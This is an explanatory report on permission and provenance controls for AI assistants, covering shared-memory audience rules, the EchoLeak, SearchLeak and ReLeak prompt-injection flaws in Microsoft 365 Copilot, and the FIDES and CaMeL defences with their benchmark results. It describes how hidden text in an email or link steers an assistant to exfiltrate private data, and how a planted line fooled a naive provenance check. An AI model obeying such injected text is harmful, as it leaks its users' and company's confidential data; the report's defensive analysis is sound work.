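*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* describes three ways to withdraw access but doesn't evaluate them. Revoking a grant deletes one record. Deleting an item also disqualifies everything derived from it, and removing a person deletes them from every stored audience and grant. The paper doesn't cover erasing the data from storage, which is a separate job after a leak. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of the research, found that deletion and access controls in other systems' shared memory did not always work consistently for different users.

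The application repeats the check before every model run, because one message can lead to several runs. An agent may call a tool and run again, or the application may retry after a timeout or switch to a backup model. Each time, the application takes a snapshot of the permissions, checks every item against it and seals the context. If the owner revokes a grant after a failed run, the retry leaves the item out. If the owner revokes it during a run, the item stays in that run's context.

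Some products make the opposite choice for tools. Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works* describes an assistant for Slack channels in which each thread keeps the connections it started with, even if an administrator later changes them. A company that removes a connection therefore has to consider threads that are still running.

### What the tests found

Liu first tested the basic rule in August 2026 on 79 synthetic scenarios, including people prying for facts from other chats, contradictory lists of participants and planted memories. The system kept every forbidden fact out of the context, included every permitted one, and failed closed in all 16 cases that called for it. Liu defined the comparison without the rule to include forbidden facts in all 79 scenarios, so the test checks the code but doesn't estimate how often ordinary systems leak.

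The accompanying audit of every route from memory into the context is more informative. One kind of summary in the agent's knowledge graph combined facts about a person without recording where each came from, so the application couldn't check it and withheld it from everyone but the owner. The audit also confirmed that looking up a forbidden name returned the same "not found" message as looking up a nonexistent one, so the lookup didn't reveal that a record existed.

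The September paper used 10,000 generated histories to test whether the rule makes an agent forget things it is allowed to use. Most comparisons included eight "distractors", similar facts about other people that the current audience was not allowed to see. Each method then chose five items for the context.

| Method | Contexts with a forbidden item | Permitted facts found, out of those needed |
|---|---|---|
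| No permission check | 82% | 67.4% |
| Separate memory for each conversation | 0% | 74.0% |
| Filter after the search | 0% | 97.2% |
| Audience rule before ranking | 0% | 97.2% |

(The 82% comes from all 100,000 contexts assembled without a check, some of which had fewer distractors.)

Keeping forbidden items out of the ranking improved recall, as pre-filtering did for documents. On one type of question, search without permissions found 97.4% of the needed facts with no distractors and 61.6% with eight. With the audience rule, recall stayed at 97.4%. Filtering after ranking did equally well only because there were so few distractors.

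Better recall had little visible effect on how often the model answered with a fact about the wrong person, which is a serious error. The model made this error in 7 of 9,984 answers without a permission check, and in none with the rule. Seven errors were too few for the planned statistical test, so the paper reports that its overall hypothesis was not established.

The 97.2% also reflects how easy the generated histories were to search. On three collections of conversations written by other researchers, the same search found 91.7%, 46.8% and 9.0% of the needed facts, with or without the rule. Those collections had no forbidden facts competing with permitted ones, so they could not test exclusion. Liu also tried the benchmark from *GateMem* (2026), which found current memory agents brittle when several people share a store, but none of its 2,218 test points had the audience labels that the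 rule needs. The evidence that the rule helps when forbidden facts compete with permitted ones therefore comes entirely from the histories Liu generated.

The main experiment assumed that the application knew who was present. A smaller study introduced faults such as missing, outdated or conflicting identities and compared four ways of handling these faults until someone resolved them.

| Response to unclear identities | Forbidden items exposed | Permitted items lost |
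|---|---|---|
| Allow access | 11 of 13 | 1 of 43 |
| Fall back to public items | 0 of 13 | 15 of 43 |
| Give the owner alone provisional access | 0 of 13 | 11 of 43 |
| Quarantine the item | 0 of 13 | 27 of 43 |

All three safe responses lose useful recall, withholding from about a quarter to nearly two-thirds of the permitted items. The faults are invented, so the everyday loss depends on how often a messaging service leaves identities unclear. A company whose staff all sign in to one workspace should lose less than a person whose agent handles unknown phone numbers and forwarded email.

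Liu also built the rule into an existing agent and ran 42 scenarios five times each. AI reviewers marked 195 of the 210 answers correct. In the other 15, the agent wrongly declined to answer. All 15 came from three scenarios that the more elaborate parts of the design are meant to handle: a private item that the owner had approved for sharing, a summary with an intersected audience, and overlapping groups. It is also unclear how much the permission check slows retrieval. With 134 stored items on a busy laptop, the two test versions had median retrieval times of roughly 0.6 and 0.8 seconds, but these figures don't separate the check from the rest of the search.

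An assistant can also recall a fact and still fail to use it well. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Assistant, Many Memories*, tested assistants on 50 real group chats with about 80,000 messages. In one chat, a group planning a trip moved its departure from 1 May to 30 April, and a good reminder had to use the new date. The best memory system scored 0.621 on recalling facts, while the same model scored 0.570 when given the whole conversation. On requests that required using those facts, the memory system scored only 0.247, while the model with the whole conversation scored 0.431. High recall in Liu's experiment therefore doesn't establish that the agent would be much help to a group.

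The rule can also remove information that a tactful assistant would use without revealing it. In the *MuPPET* chats, a note about an employee's chronic illness might include a wish to avoid extra work. A good reply to the group would decline the work without mentioning the illness. In the group chat, the audience rule would withhold both facts from the agent, which might then volunteer the employee for the work. The owner could prevent this by storing the preference separately and approving it for the group, but she would have to think of doing so in advance.

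### When a whole channel reads the answer

Company documents do have reader lists, but an assistant in a shared channel may check them only for the person it acts for, and not for everyone who will read its answer. A white paper by the OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops identity standards, gives the example of a chief financial officer (CFO) whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The CFO may see salaries, so the agent can retrieve them, and everyone in the channel then reads the answer. Amazon's design for carrying a user's authority to the data would not prevent this, because the CFO is authorised to see the salaries.

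Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, recommends intersecting the permissions of all the readers before retrieval. If P(u) is the set of documents that person u may read, a channel with members u₁ to uₙ gets only

P(u₁) ∩ P(u₂) ∩ … ∩ P(uₙ)

This is the same audience rule, except that it uses each document's reader list instead of the list of people who were present. Kolhe works on agent security at Okta, an identity company with a commercial interest in the approach. The article supports the approach with four serious vulnerabilities from 2025, but all four involved attackers, so they are poor evidence of how often colleagues see information they shouldn't in an ordinary channel.

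Limiting the assistant to documents that every channel member may read protects restricted documents but makes answers less informative, especially in large channels. If each of 20 members could read a random 90% of the documents, only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, would be open to all of them. Colleagues' permissions usually overlap more than that, but adding one contractor with narrow access could still prevent the assistant from using most of a team's documents. The application also needs up-to-date permissions for every member, and it can't account for people who join later and read old answers.

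Glean, a workplace search company, uses a cruder version that avoids calculating the overlap. According to Glean's *Manage permissions and security*, its public replies in Slack draw only on material that anyone in the organisation can search for or that is open to the public. In a forum post, *Make Slack Option C follows with SharePoint permissions at document folder level*, a customer complains that the assistant withheld HR and finance documents even when everyone in the channel had permission to read them. To get public answers, the customer would have had to open the whole site to all staff, so the cautious filter gave them a reason to loosen the underlying permissions.

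A private reply avoids the problem because only the asker sees it. Glean's *Slack automatic responses* recommends replying privately and letting the asker post the answer. The same customer found that teammates then couldn't easily see or correct answers, and worried that someone might trust a wrong answer nobody else had seen.

Letting the asker publish the answer also makes disclosure depend on personal judgement instead of a permission rule. In Teams group chats, Microsoft lets Copilot retrieve whatever the asker may read. If some members lack access to a source, the asker gets a private preview and can approve or reject it for the group. This is more flexible than using the intersection of members' permissions, because a manager can share one harmless figure from a restricted file. But the asker may not be the person responsible for the file, and could disclose the answer by approving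 it carelessly. If the asker rejects it, the group receives a message that Copilot could not share a response, which may hint at restricted material.

When it is hard to tell what everyone present may see, the simplest control is to refuse to reply. Glean never replies in Slack channels that include people from outside the organisation, and administrators cannot change this. This makes the assistant useless in those channels, even for questions about public documents. OpenAI restricted only memory in ChatGPT's group chats. *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) explains that ChatGPT neither used personal memories in group chats nor created new ones from them. This prevented leaks between chats, but it also meant ChatGPT couldn't carry a group's decisions into later conversations. OpenAI began retiring group chats in July 2026 to simplify the product, according to *Retiring group chats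 in ChatGPT*.

Anthropic's Slack assistant gives each channel its own access instead of comparing the rights of individual readers. An administrator chooses the channel's connections, and everyone in the channel uses the same ones. Memories from public channels are available across the workspace, while each private channel's memories are kept in its own store. A junior analyst and the CFO therefore get the same answer, whatever their own rights. However, adding someone to the channel also gives them access to whatever the assistant can reach there, including records they could not open themselves, so the administrator has to choose connections that suit every present and future member. According to a separate Anthropic help page, the assistant can also use a person's own connections for that person's tasks in a channel, once they allow it. If the CFO allowed this and asked about pay, the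 salaries could again appear in front of everyone.

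## EchoLeak: a leak that document permissions did not prevent

The controls described so far limit who may read an item, but most do not check who wrote it. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, then part of Aim Security, reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that depended on this gap. They called it EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finished the fix in May, and the researchers disclosed the flaw on 11 June.

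An outsider could exploit EchoLeak by sending an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, its search could place that email in the same context as the employee's private files and messages. The email's text could then steer the model into sending some of that material out of the company. The employee did not have to open the email or click anything, and Fortune (2025) described the flaw as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent.

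Anything in Copilot's context was at risk, including the chat history and any files the search had found (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). Aim Labs knew of no affected customers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Microsoft also found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

Copilot's permission model limited each employee to files she could open, and it enforced that limit in this case. The employee was entitled to open every file Copilot retrieved, and the attacker's email was in her own mailbox. A permission filter inside the search, like the one OGX uses, would have returned the same passages.

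Ravia compares the flaw to a program with few privileges using a more powerful one to reach protected data, which is another example of the confused deputy problem. The sender had no right to read the company's files, so the attack worked through Copilot, which was allowed to read them.

In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a similar flaw affecting Copilot's enterprise search. An attacker could have used it to take emails, calendar entries and files after a user clicked one link to a Microsoft address, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* reports that Microsoft has fixed this flaw too.

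On 3 December 2026, the team that found EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, published three more zero-click flaws under the name ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft patched them between September and November and that Cato knew of no affected customers. Each flaw let data leave Microsoft's systems by a different route. The researchers traced all three to Copilot's failure to reliably distinguish untrusted content from legitimate instructions, which the EchoLeak patch had not fixed.

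### Checking who wrote the text

A provenance check would be based on who could have written an item and how much the company trusts them. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the flaw, recommends provenance-based access control, better filters and a prompt divided into separate parts.

The application has to keep the record of where each piece of text came from, because the model receives everything as one stream. Simon Willison (2025), the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", also makes this point in a commentary on Ravia's report.

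The record also has to come from the code that fetched the item. If the application relied on a statement of origin inside the text, an attacker could write a false one. Shah and Kathrotia describe a test in which one planted line got past a naive provenance check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Linking each tool result to the call that produced it prevented this bypass.

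Microsoft now lets administrators stop Copilot from using email from outside the organisation, a simple provenance check described in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026). The setting is off by default. It reached public preview by August 2026, and general release is due in February 2027. It compares the sender's domain with the organisation's own list and does not inspect the message. If it excludes something a user asks for, Copilot tells the user that the information is restricted.

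This option would keep an email like the one in EchoLeak out of the context. Ravia wrote that no administrator's setting could have done so at the time. But the option would exclude all external email, including Harlow Freight's, so the sales employee from the earlier examples could no longer ask Copilot what Harlow had written about its renewal. Because the option checks only the sender's domain, an attacker's text might still get through if a colleague forwarded it. It also would not have stopped SearchLeak, where the attacker's instructions came from a link.

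### The rule against combining three things

Willison calls the underlying problem the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Any system with all three is open to the same kind of theft, so a designer should remove at least one.

Each choice has a drawback for a workplace assistant. Without private data, Copilot could not answer questions about the company's work. Microsoft's new option removes one source of untrusted content, but it also removes much useful correspondence. Blocking the routes by which data can leave seems to sacrifice less, but the company has to find them all. EchoLeak got past separate controls on links and on the browser's outside connections, and ReLeak used three more routes, one of them from a code-running environment that was supposed to have no access to outside networks.

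The rule is a good first test of a design because it needs no measurements. But it treats the application as a whole, so an agent that reads an outside email in the morning and sends a message in the afternoon has all three properties, even if the email had no influence on the message. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper whose designs impose a similar restriction, preventing agents from doing arbitrary tasks in order to make them more secure.

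Information-flow control applies the rule more finely. Software labels each piece of data, carries the labels through every calculation, and checks them before data leave the system or an action takes effect. The early system ADEPT worked this way, giving each file the highest classification of anything that went into it. Two designs from 2025, FIDES and CaMeL, apply the same principle to agents.

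### FIDES: labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent design by Microsoft researchers. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an attacker could have written or altered the data. The confidentiality label can be "public" or "secret", or a list of the people who may read the data.

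When the agent combines two items, the result is untrusted if either item is, and only people who may read both items may read the result. The audience rule for an assistant's memory treats summaries the same way. A model's output inherits the combined labels of everything in its context, because the software can't determine exactly which parts influenced it.

Before each tool call, code outside the model can enforce two rules:

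- **Integrity:** An action with consequences may go ahead only if trusted data led to it.
- **Confidentiality:** Data may go to a set of recipients R only if R ⊆ S, where S is the set of people who may read the data.

Using both the confidentiality rule and the integrity rule gives the strongest protection. With the confidentiality rule alone, an injected instruction could still trigger an action, but the data would not reach anyone not entitled to them. The integrity rule alone would let a user send a restricted file to someone new, on the assumption that she meant to.

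An ordinary agent soon becomes useless under these rules, because once it reads an outside email, its whole context is untrusted and it can't take consequential actions for the rest of the conversation. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the main model only the variable's name. If a task requires reading the text, a second, isolated model with no tools reads it, and its answer goes into another variable. This arrangement comes from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023).

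Suppose the sales employee asks an agent to summarise Harlow Freight's latest email and send the summary to her manager, who was copied in on it. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the email to send Harlow's contract to an outside address. FIDES would handle the request as follows:

1. The main model asks for the email. The code labels the body untrusted, with the sender, the employee and the manager as its readers, and stores it in a variable.
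2. The main model asks the isolated model to summarise that variable. The isolated model reads the hidden instruction, but it has neither the contract nor a tool for sending it. The code stores the summary in a second variable with the same labels.
3. The main model asks to send the second variable to the manager. The choice of action and recipient came from the employee's trusted request, the policy allows untrusted text in the body of a message, and the manager is one of the permitted readers. The code sends the message.

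The hidden instruction never reaches the model that chooses the actions. If the manager had not been copied in, the confidentiality rule would have blocked the message, even though the employee had requested it. A company could avoid such blocks by applying only the integrity rule to messages between colleagues.

Some tasks require the agent to act on what an email contains. For example, the employee might say "If Harlow wants a meeting, put it in my calendar", and the next step then depends on whether the email requests one. FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no and show only that to the main model. An attacker may be able to change the answer but can't fit a new instruction into it. The policy can therefore allow the calendar entry, at the risk of adding a false meeting.

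Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark also used for Progent. An ordinary agent allowed 152 successful attacks. A defence that asks the model to discard unnecessary tools allowed 20, and FIDES with its rules switched on allowed none.

Under the benchmark's own scoring, three attacks against FIDES succeeded. The researchers inspected every success the benchmark recorded and excluded those where a rule had blocked the action, the policy permitted it, or the attack only altered text. A company that cares about false summaries might count the attacks that only altered text.

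The labels were also as good as they could be, because the researchers marked as untrusted every field that any attack in the benchmark used. A company would have to label its fields without knowing which ones attacks will use.

This protection reduced the amount of useful work. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed with no attack under way:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
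|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, rules enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, rules enforced | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

In the paper's headline result, FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent restricted by the same rules. Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 50% of tasks and the unprotected agent completed 84%. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the restricted agent grew to 16 points.

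Some failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or making unnecessary calls, which a better model might avoid. Others were intended, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file, for example to schedule a payment, and FIDES refuses when such instructions come from untrusted text. It would still refuse with a better model.

### CaMeL: a plan written before the email arrives

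Google DeepMind's CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", makes the separation stricter. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that a planning model receives the user's trusted request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the Harlow request, the plan might look like this:

```
email = get_latest_email(sender="Harlow Freight")
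summary = isolated_model("Summarise this email", email)
send_message(to="manager", text=summary)
```

The planning model writes all three lines before anything fetches the email, so the hidden instruction cannot add a fourth. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the plan line by line and tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. At the second line, an isolated model with no tools reads the email. Before the third line, the interpreter passes the proposed call and its tags to a policy, a Python function that returns allow or deny. The policy could check, for instance, that the manager is allowed to read the summary. The interpreter can also ask the user to confirm an action, according to TechSpot.

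The fixed plan protects the choice of actions but not the data they use. Suppose the employee asks the agent to send the summary to whichever colleague the email mentions. The attacker can't change the plan but can put a different address in the email. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models CaMeL mathematically, gives an example in which an injected instruction cannot change a message's subject or body, but the recipient's address comes from the untrusted email. The address keeps its untrusted label even after the isolated model extracts it, so a policy can refuse to send anything to an untrusted address.

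CaMeL's planner has to write code to handle tool results without seeing them, so it needs each tool's output format in advance. FIDES's main model can read trusted results as they arrive and change its plan.

Willison (2025) welcomed the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" towards a robust solution. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that, in the original AgentDojo tests, CaMeL was far more secure than discarding unneeded tools or marking untrusted text in the prompt, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks.

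Peters-Gill and colleagues then examined whether the protection survives when several agents work together. They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialist agents, with a coordinator to receive the user's request and assign the work. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each setup, with no CaMeL policies switched on, so the results show what the separation of plan and data achieves by itself. The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded:

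| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Labels kept between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

The few attacks that succeeded when CaMeL ran in each agent all had the same cause. The coordinator put untrusted text, such as a summary of a web page, into its instructions to another agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and planned from it. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the label marking the text as untrusted was lost when the coordinator passed the text on, much as a user's identity can be lost in a chain of agents.

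The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The receiving agent's planner gets only the instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The data keeps its labels, so policies can still use them.

The loss of useful work varied with the model. On AssetOpsBench, a test of multi-step professional tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one for those two. The loss may therefore shrink as models improve, although 13 points is still a large loss for a company to accept.

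*CaMeLoT* addresses a different limitation, that CaMeL checks one tool call at a time. Such a check can't naturally express a rule about a whole run, such as "resolve or escalate every incident ticket before finishing". It may also catch a problem only after earlier steps have run. For example, if a plan disconnects a computer from the network without the required approval, CaMeL doesn't block it until it reaches that step.

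CaMeLoT turns the plan into a map of every path the plan could take and checks the map before any tool runs. If one path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the planning model, which tries to repair the plan. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans. Checks that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular email, can only happen when the plan runs.

### Harm that correct labels allow

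The hidden text in Harlow's email can still corrupt the summary. It might make the isolated model omit a complaint or report the wrong renewal date, and the manager would receive the false summary through a permitted message. A stricter policy could block all untrusted text in messages, but then the agent couldn't send summaries of outside email.

An attacker can also influence choices the plan already contains. If the plan says to alert the legal team when a customer threatens to cancel, an attacker can trigger the alert with a false threat. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach, because the plan specified both outcomes. How serious this is depends on how much harm the worse outcome can do.

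An agent's choices can also leak private information. For example, the employee might ask the agent to invite Harlow to an event if Harlow's contract is worth more than $1 million. The invitation contains no figure, but anyone who knows the rule can infer that the contract exceeds that amount. FIDES tracks only direct movements of data, so it would not detect this. Costa and colleagues rejected a stricter guarantee because it would essentially bar the agent from any publicly visible action after reading something private.

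A model can also make a bad decision from trusted data. In one banking test, FIDES had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious payment. It classified a payment as suspicious because of its size and changed the password without reading the payment's description. Every label was correct, and the rules allowed the action.

FIDES and CaMeL both trust the user's request, but in SearchLeak a link supplied the instructions to Copilot. An application that labelled every incoming request "trusted" would also trust the attacker's words. To avoid this, it would need to record whether the user had written the request.

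The other gap is that FIDES, as tested, checks only tool calls and treats replies to the user as harmless. In EchoLeak, the data left through Copilot's reply, without any tool for sending messages. Costa and colleagues note that the same check can cover replies. A product whose replies can trigger outside connections would need to check them too, particularly if one isolated model reads an outside email and a confidential file together.

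Labels can also disappear when an agent condenses its history or memories. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48 of them, merging memories kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use. Storing a label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. But if a long summary takes the lowest trust level of anything in it, one outside email makes the whole summary untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or tracking the source of each claim.

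### Injection detectors under adaptive attack

When Aim Labs found EchoLeak, Copilot already had a classifier that scanned incoming text and was supposed to stop injected instructions before they reached the model. It did not stop EchoLeak, and its 2026 version did not stop ReLeak either.

Ravia says such detectors struggle partly because ordinary business email is full of instructions to people, so an attack can look much like a normal message. Developers also have few good examples of real attacks to train on. Ravia's team developed a competing product, which gives it an interest in stressing these weaknesses, but Microsoft patched the flaws the team reported.

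The ReLeak research is also a better test than most benchmarks because the attacker could learn from failed attempts. The researchers used AI agents to write malicious prompts and test them against Copilot. *Infosecurity Magazine* doesn't report how many attempts this took, so we know that a determined attacker could get past the detector but not how often it stops ordinary attacks.

A perfect score against a fixed set of attacks means much less. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the multi-agent test without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this result as immunity, and cite a large adaptive test in which attackers had some success against every leading model. That evidence concerns the models' own resistance, not separate detectors, but models and detectors both have to recognise an attack from its text.

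Rewording an email does not change its label, so an attacker facing FIDES or CaMeL would instead look for a source with the wrong label, an unchecked route for sending data out, or a harmful action that the policy permits. The published tests of both systems used fixed attacks, so they provide little evidence of how easily someone could find such gaps in a real company.

Detectors still have practical advantages. A company can add one without redesigning its agent or labelling its data, and it might catch an email written to distort a summary, which the label rules would let through.

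Costa and colleagues mention changing a document's label from untrusted to trusted once a detector has cleared it. That would recover some of the lost work, but the guarantee would then be only as reliable as the detector, and they warn against weakening the guarantee too far. It is safer to discard email the detector finds suspicious and keep the untrusted label on everything else, because an attack the detector misses still has to pass the check before a tool call.

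## The Microsoft Copilot confidential-email fault: what happens when a check fails

Unlike EchoLeak, the failure of another Copilot control in early 2026 involved no attacker. From at least 21 January, Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled "Confidential" that companies had configured it not to use.

A sensitivity label is a tag, such as "Internal" or "Confidential", on a file or email. Unless the label also encrypts the item, Copilot can still use the text. An administrator can prevent this with a data loss prevention (DLP) rule in Purview, Microsoft's data-protection software, that excludes items with the label. In 2025, Microsoft announced that DLP rules would cover emails as well as files, starting with a preview that June.

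A file permission controls whether a person may read a file, while a DLP rule controls whether Copilot may process it. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who can open a library of board papers because someone gave a project group access three years ago. If the analyst asks about the latest quarter, Copilot summarises the papers. A DLP rule can keep the papers out of Copilot without removing anyone's access to them.

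### Four weeks, two mail folders

The Stack, a technology news site, saw Microsoft's log of the fault (CW1226324). Microsoft opened the log on 3 February and, within three hours, traced the problem to a "code issue" and began deploying a patch. A week later, Microsoft moved the fault's start date back to 21 January. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), so the fault itself may be older. The Stack could not establish whether the date marks those reports or an update that broke the rule.

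The patch took much longer to reach everyone. On 18 February Microsoft was still contacting some affected customers, and by 20 February the fix had reached most affected environments, according to TechInformed. Few people had noticed the alert in its first two weeks, perhaps because it described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", which sounds like a quality problem. Knutsson notes in *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security* that Microsoft tagged the fault as an advisory, which usually signals limited scope, but did not disclose how many organisations it affected.

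The fault involved the Sent Items and Drafts folders in the desktop version of Outlook. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent messages presumably include the earlier emails in the thread, so Copilot may have read some incoming mail too.

ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports Microsoft's position that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users* (Shrivastava, 2026) cites a BBC report that a notice about the fault had appeared on an NHS England support dashboard. The NHS said that any processed emails stayed available only to their authors and that no patient data had leaked.

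This defence is plausible as an account of who saw the emails, because both folders hold the user's own mail. But an exclusion rule matters only for items the user may already read, since the permission check removes the rest. The defence would therefore apply to any failure of the rule, including a total one. Microsoft conceded that Copilot should have excluded the emails.

Tony Redmond, writing for Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, accepts that drafts matter less because nobody else has seen them, but says "a policy is a policy". A company may also want to keep a text away from the model even though its author can already read it. For example, if Copilot summarises a draft redundancy plan, the author may paste the summary into unlabelled meeting notes that many people read. The Stack asked Microsoft whether information had left customers' organisations or crossed internal boundaries, but Microsoft's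 statement did not answer directly.

What a user is "already authorised" to see can include a great deal. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that security experts worry about how much employees' existing permissions turn out to allow. Broad permissions matter less for a person's own drafts than for Bertram's board papers, where the DLP rule may be the only control compensating for an old permission.

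Another critic, Harry Mylonas, a governance architect at the rival cloud company AWS, told The Stack that a customer's security is only as strong as the provider's latest code change. Banerjee (2026) asked on Microsoft's forum, in *If emails marked with sensitivity labels can become available to Copilot*, how vulnerable the fault left customers. Vasil Michev, a volunteer moderator, replied that nothing can protect data from code changes.

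Michev's answer is slightly too pessimistic. Bertram describes Double Key Encryption, in which the customer holds one of two keys and Microsoft cannot decrypt a file alone. A fault in Copilot's code therefore could not expose the text. However, the customer has to run its own key service, and users cannot use Copilot on those files at all. A simpler option is to encrypt the file and withhold only users' right to extract text. This blocks summaries even where the DLP rule does not apply, but users can no longer copy from the file.

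### Did the check fail, or did it never run?

An exclusion rule can fail in two ways. The application may call the check, get an error and let the email through, which is called failing open. Or the code that fetches mail from one folder may never call the check, so there is no error to handle.

Public information does not show which of these happened. Microsoft's advisory attributed the fault to a code issue that let Copilot pick up items from the two folders even though they had confidential labels. A timeout or an overloaded server would probably have affected mail in every folder, so the pattern suggests a fault in how Copilot handled those two. The code may have skipped the check there, or it may have run the check, failed to read the label and treated the emails as unlabelled. Microsoft later called the fix a "configuration update", which fits either explanation. Redmond called for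 a post-incident report explaining whether the fault had always existed or came in with a later change.

Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) documents a clear case of the second kind in the same product. A background service looked up each file's label through its SharePoint or OneDrive address. A file on an employee's own computer had no such address, so the rule did not apply to it, whatever its label. Microsoft changed the Office applications to pass the label to the service directly, and scheduled the change for April and May 2026.

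According to Microsoft's documentation from that spring, the rule also does not cover emails sent before 2025, calendar invitations, or files that a user uploads into a prompt. These gaps are less troubling than the email fault because administrators can read about and plan around them, but an employee who uploads a confidential file may not know that no check applies.

Failing closed on errors would not close any of these gaps, because the code can't respond to a check's failure if it never calls the check. In a stronger design, the code that assembles the context accepts an item only if a recorded permit decision accompanies it, so an item from a forgotten folder would be excluded because it has no permit. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, suggests something similar for whole products in The News International's *Microsoft Copilot bug exposes confidential emails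 to AI*, calling for AI tools to be private by default and opt-in.

Tests can find the remaining gaps. Redmond sent himself a confidential email about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. The fix had arrived by then, and Copilot refused to disclose the contents. A company could plant a similar email in every folder and repeat the question each day. This would test the same route that users take, including any code the provider changed overnight. Redmond argues that Sent Items was an obvious place for Microsoft to look.

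### Safe defaults for different failures

When an application does call a check, it needs a response ready for each way the check can fail. For a workplace assistant that reads company documents, reasonable defaults would be:

| What happens | Safe default | What to tell the user |
|---|---|---|
| The policy service times out | Retry briefly, then leave the item out or refuse the action | The assistant could not check access to some sources, and the user can try again |
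| An item has no label | Treat it as restricted until someone classifies it | The assistant can use only classified files, and a named team can help |
| A permission may be out of date | Check again at the source, and refuse if that is impossible | The assistant could not confirm current access |
| The answer is neither permit nor deny | Treat it as deny and alert the operators | The same message as for a timeout |
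| Only some sources or checks respond | Use what passed if a partial answer is still useful, and otherwise refuse | Which sources the answer covers |

A timeout needs a different message from a refusal, because retrying may fix a timeout but won't change a refusal. Neither message should name the file, because that would reveal that it exists, as with Ahmed's partial answers.

Even when a DLP rule works as designed, Copilot can reveal that an excluded item exists. Microsoft explains that the item may still appear among the citations, and in Redmond's test Copilot said it had found an email before declining to disclose it. This does little harm when the user can already open the item, and it tells them where to look. *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) reports that since November 2026 companies have also been able to add a link to their own compliance page, which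 could tell employees how to question a wrong label.

Missing labels are the hardest case commercially. Microsoft's rule for stored files and emails matches only the labels an administrator selects, so an unlabelled item passes. IDM's *Copilot Gets Sensitive Data Guardrails in Purview* warns that this leaves organisations without mature labelling incompletely protected. In the damaged-label experiment by Liu and colleagues, failing closed removed leaks from missing labels and barely affected answer quality, but only an eighth of the labels were missing. If a company had labelled only a tenth of its files, failing closed would block most of what Copilot can read.

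Leaving the files open can also delay deployment. IDM cites a Gartner survey in which 40% of organisations delayed Copilot by at least three months because of worries about oversharing.

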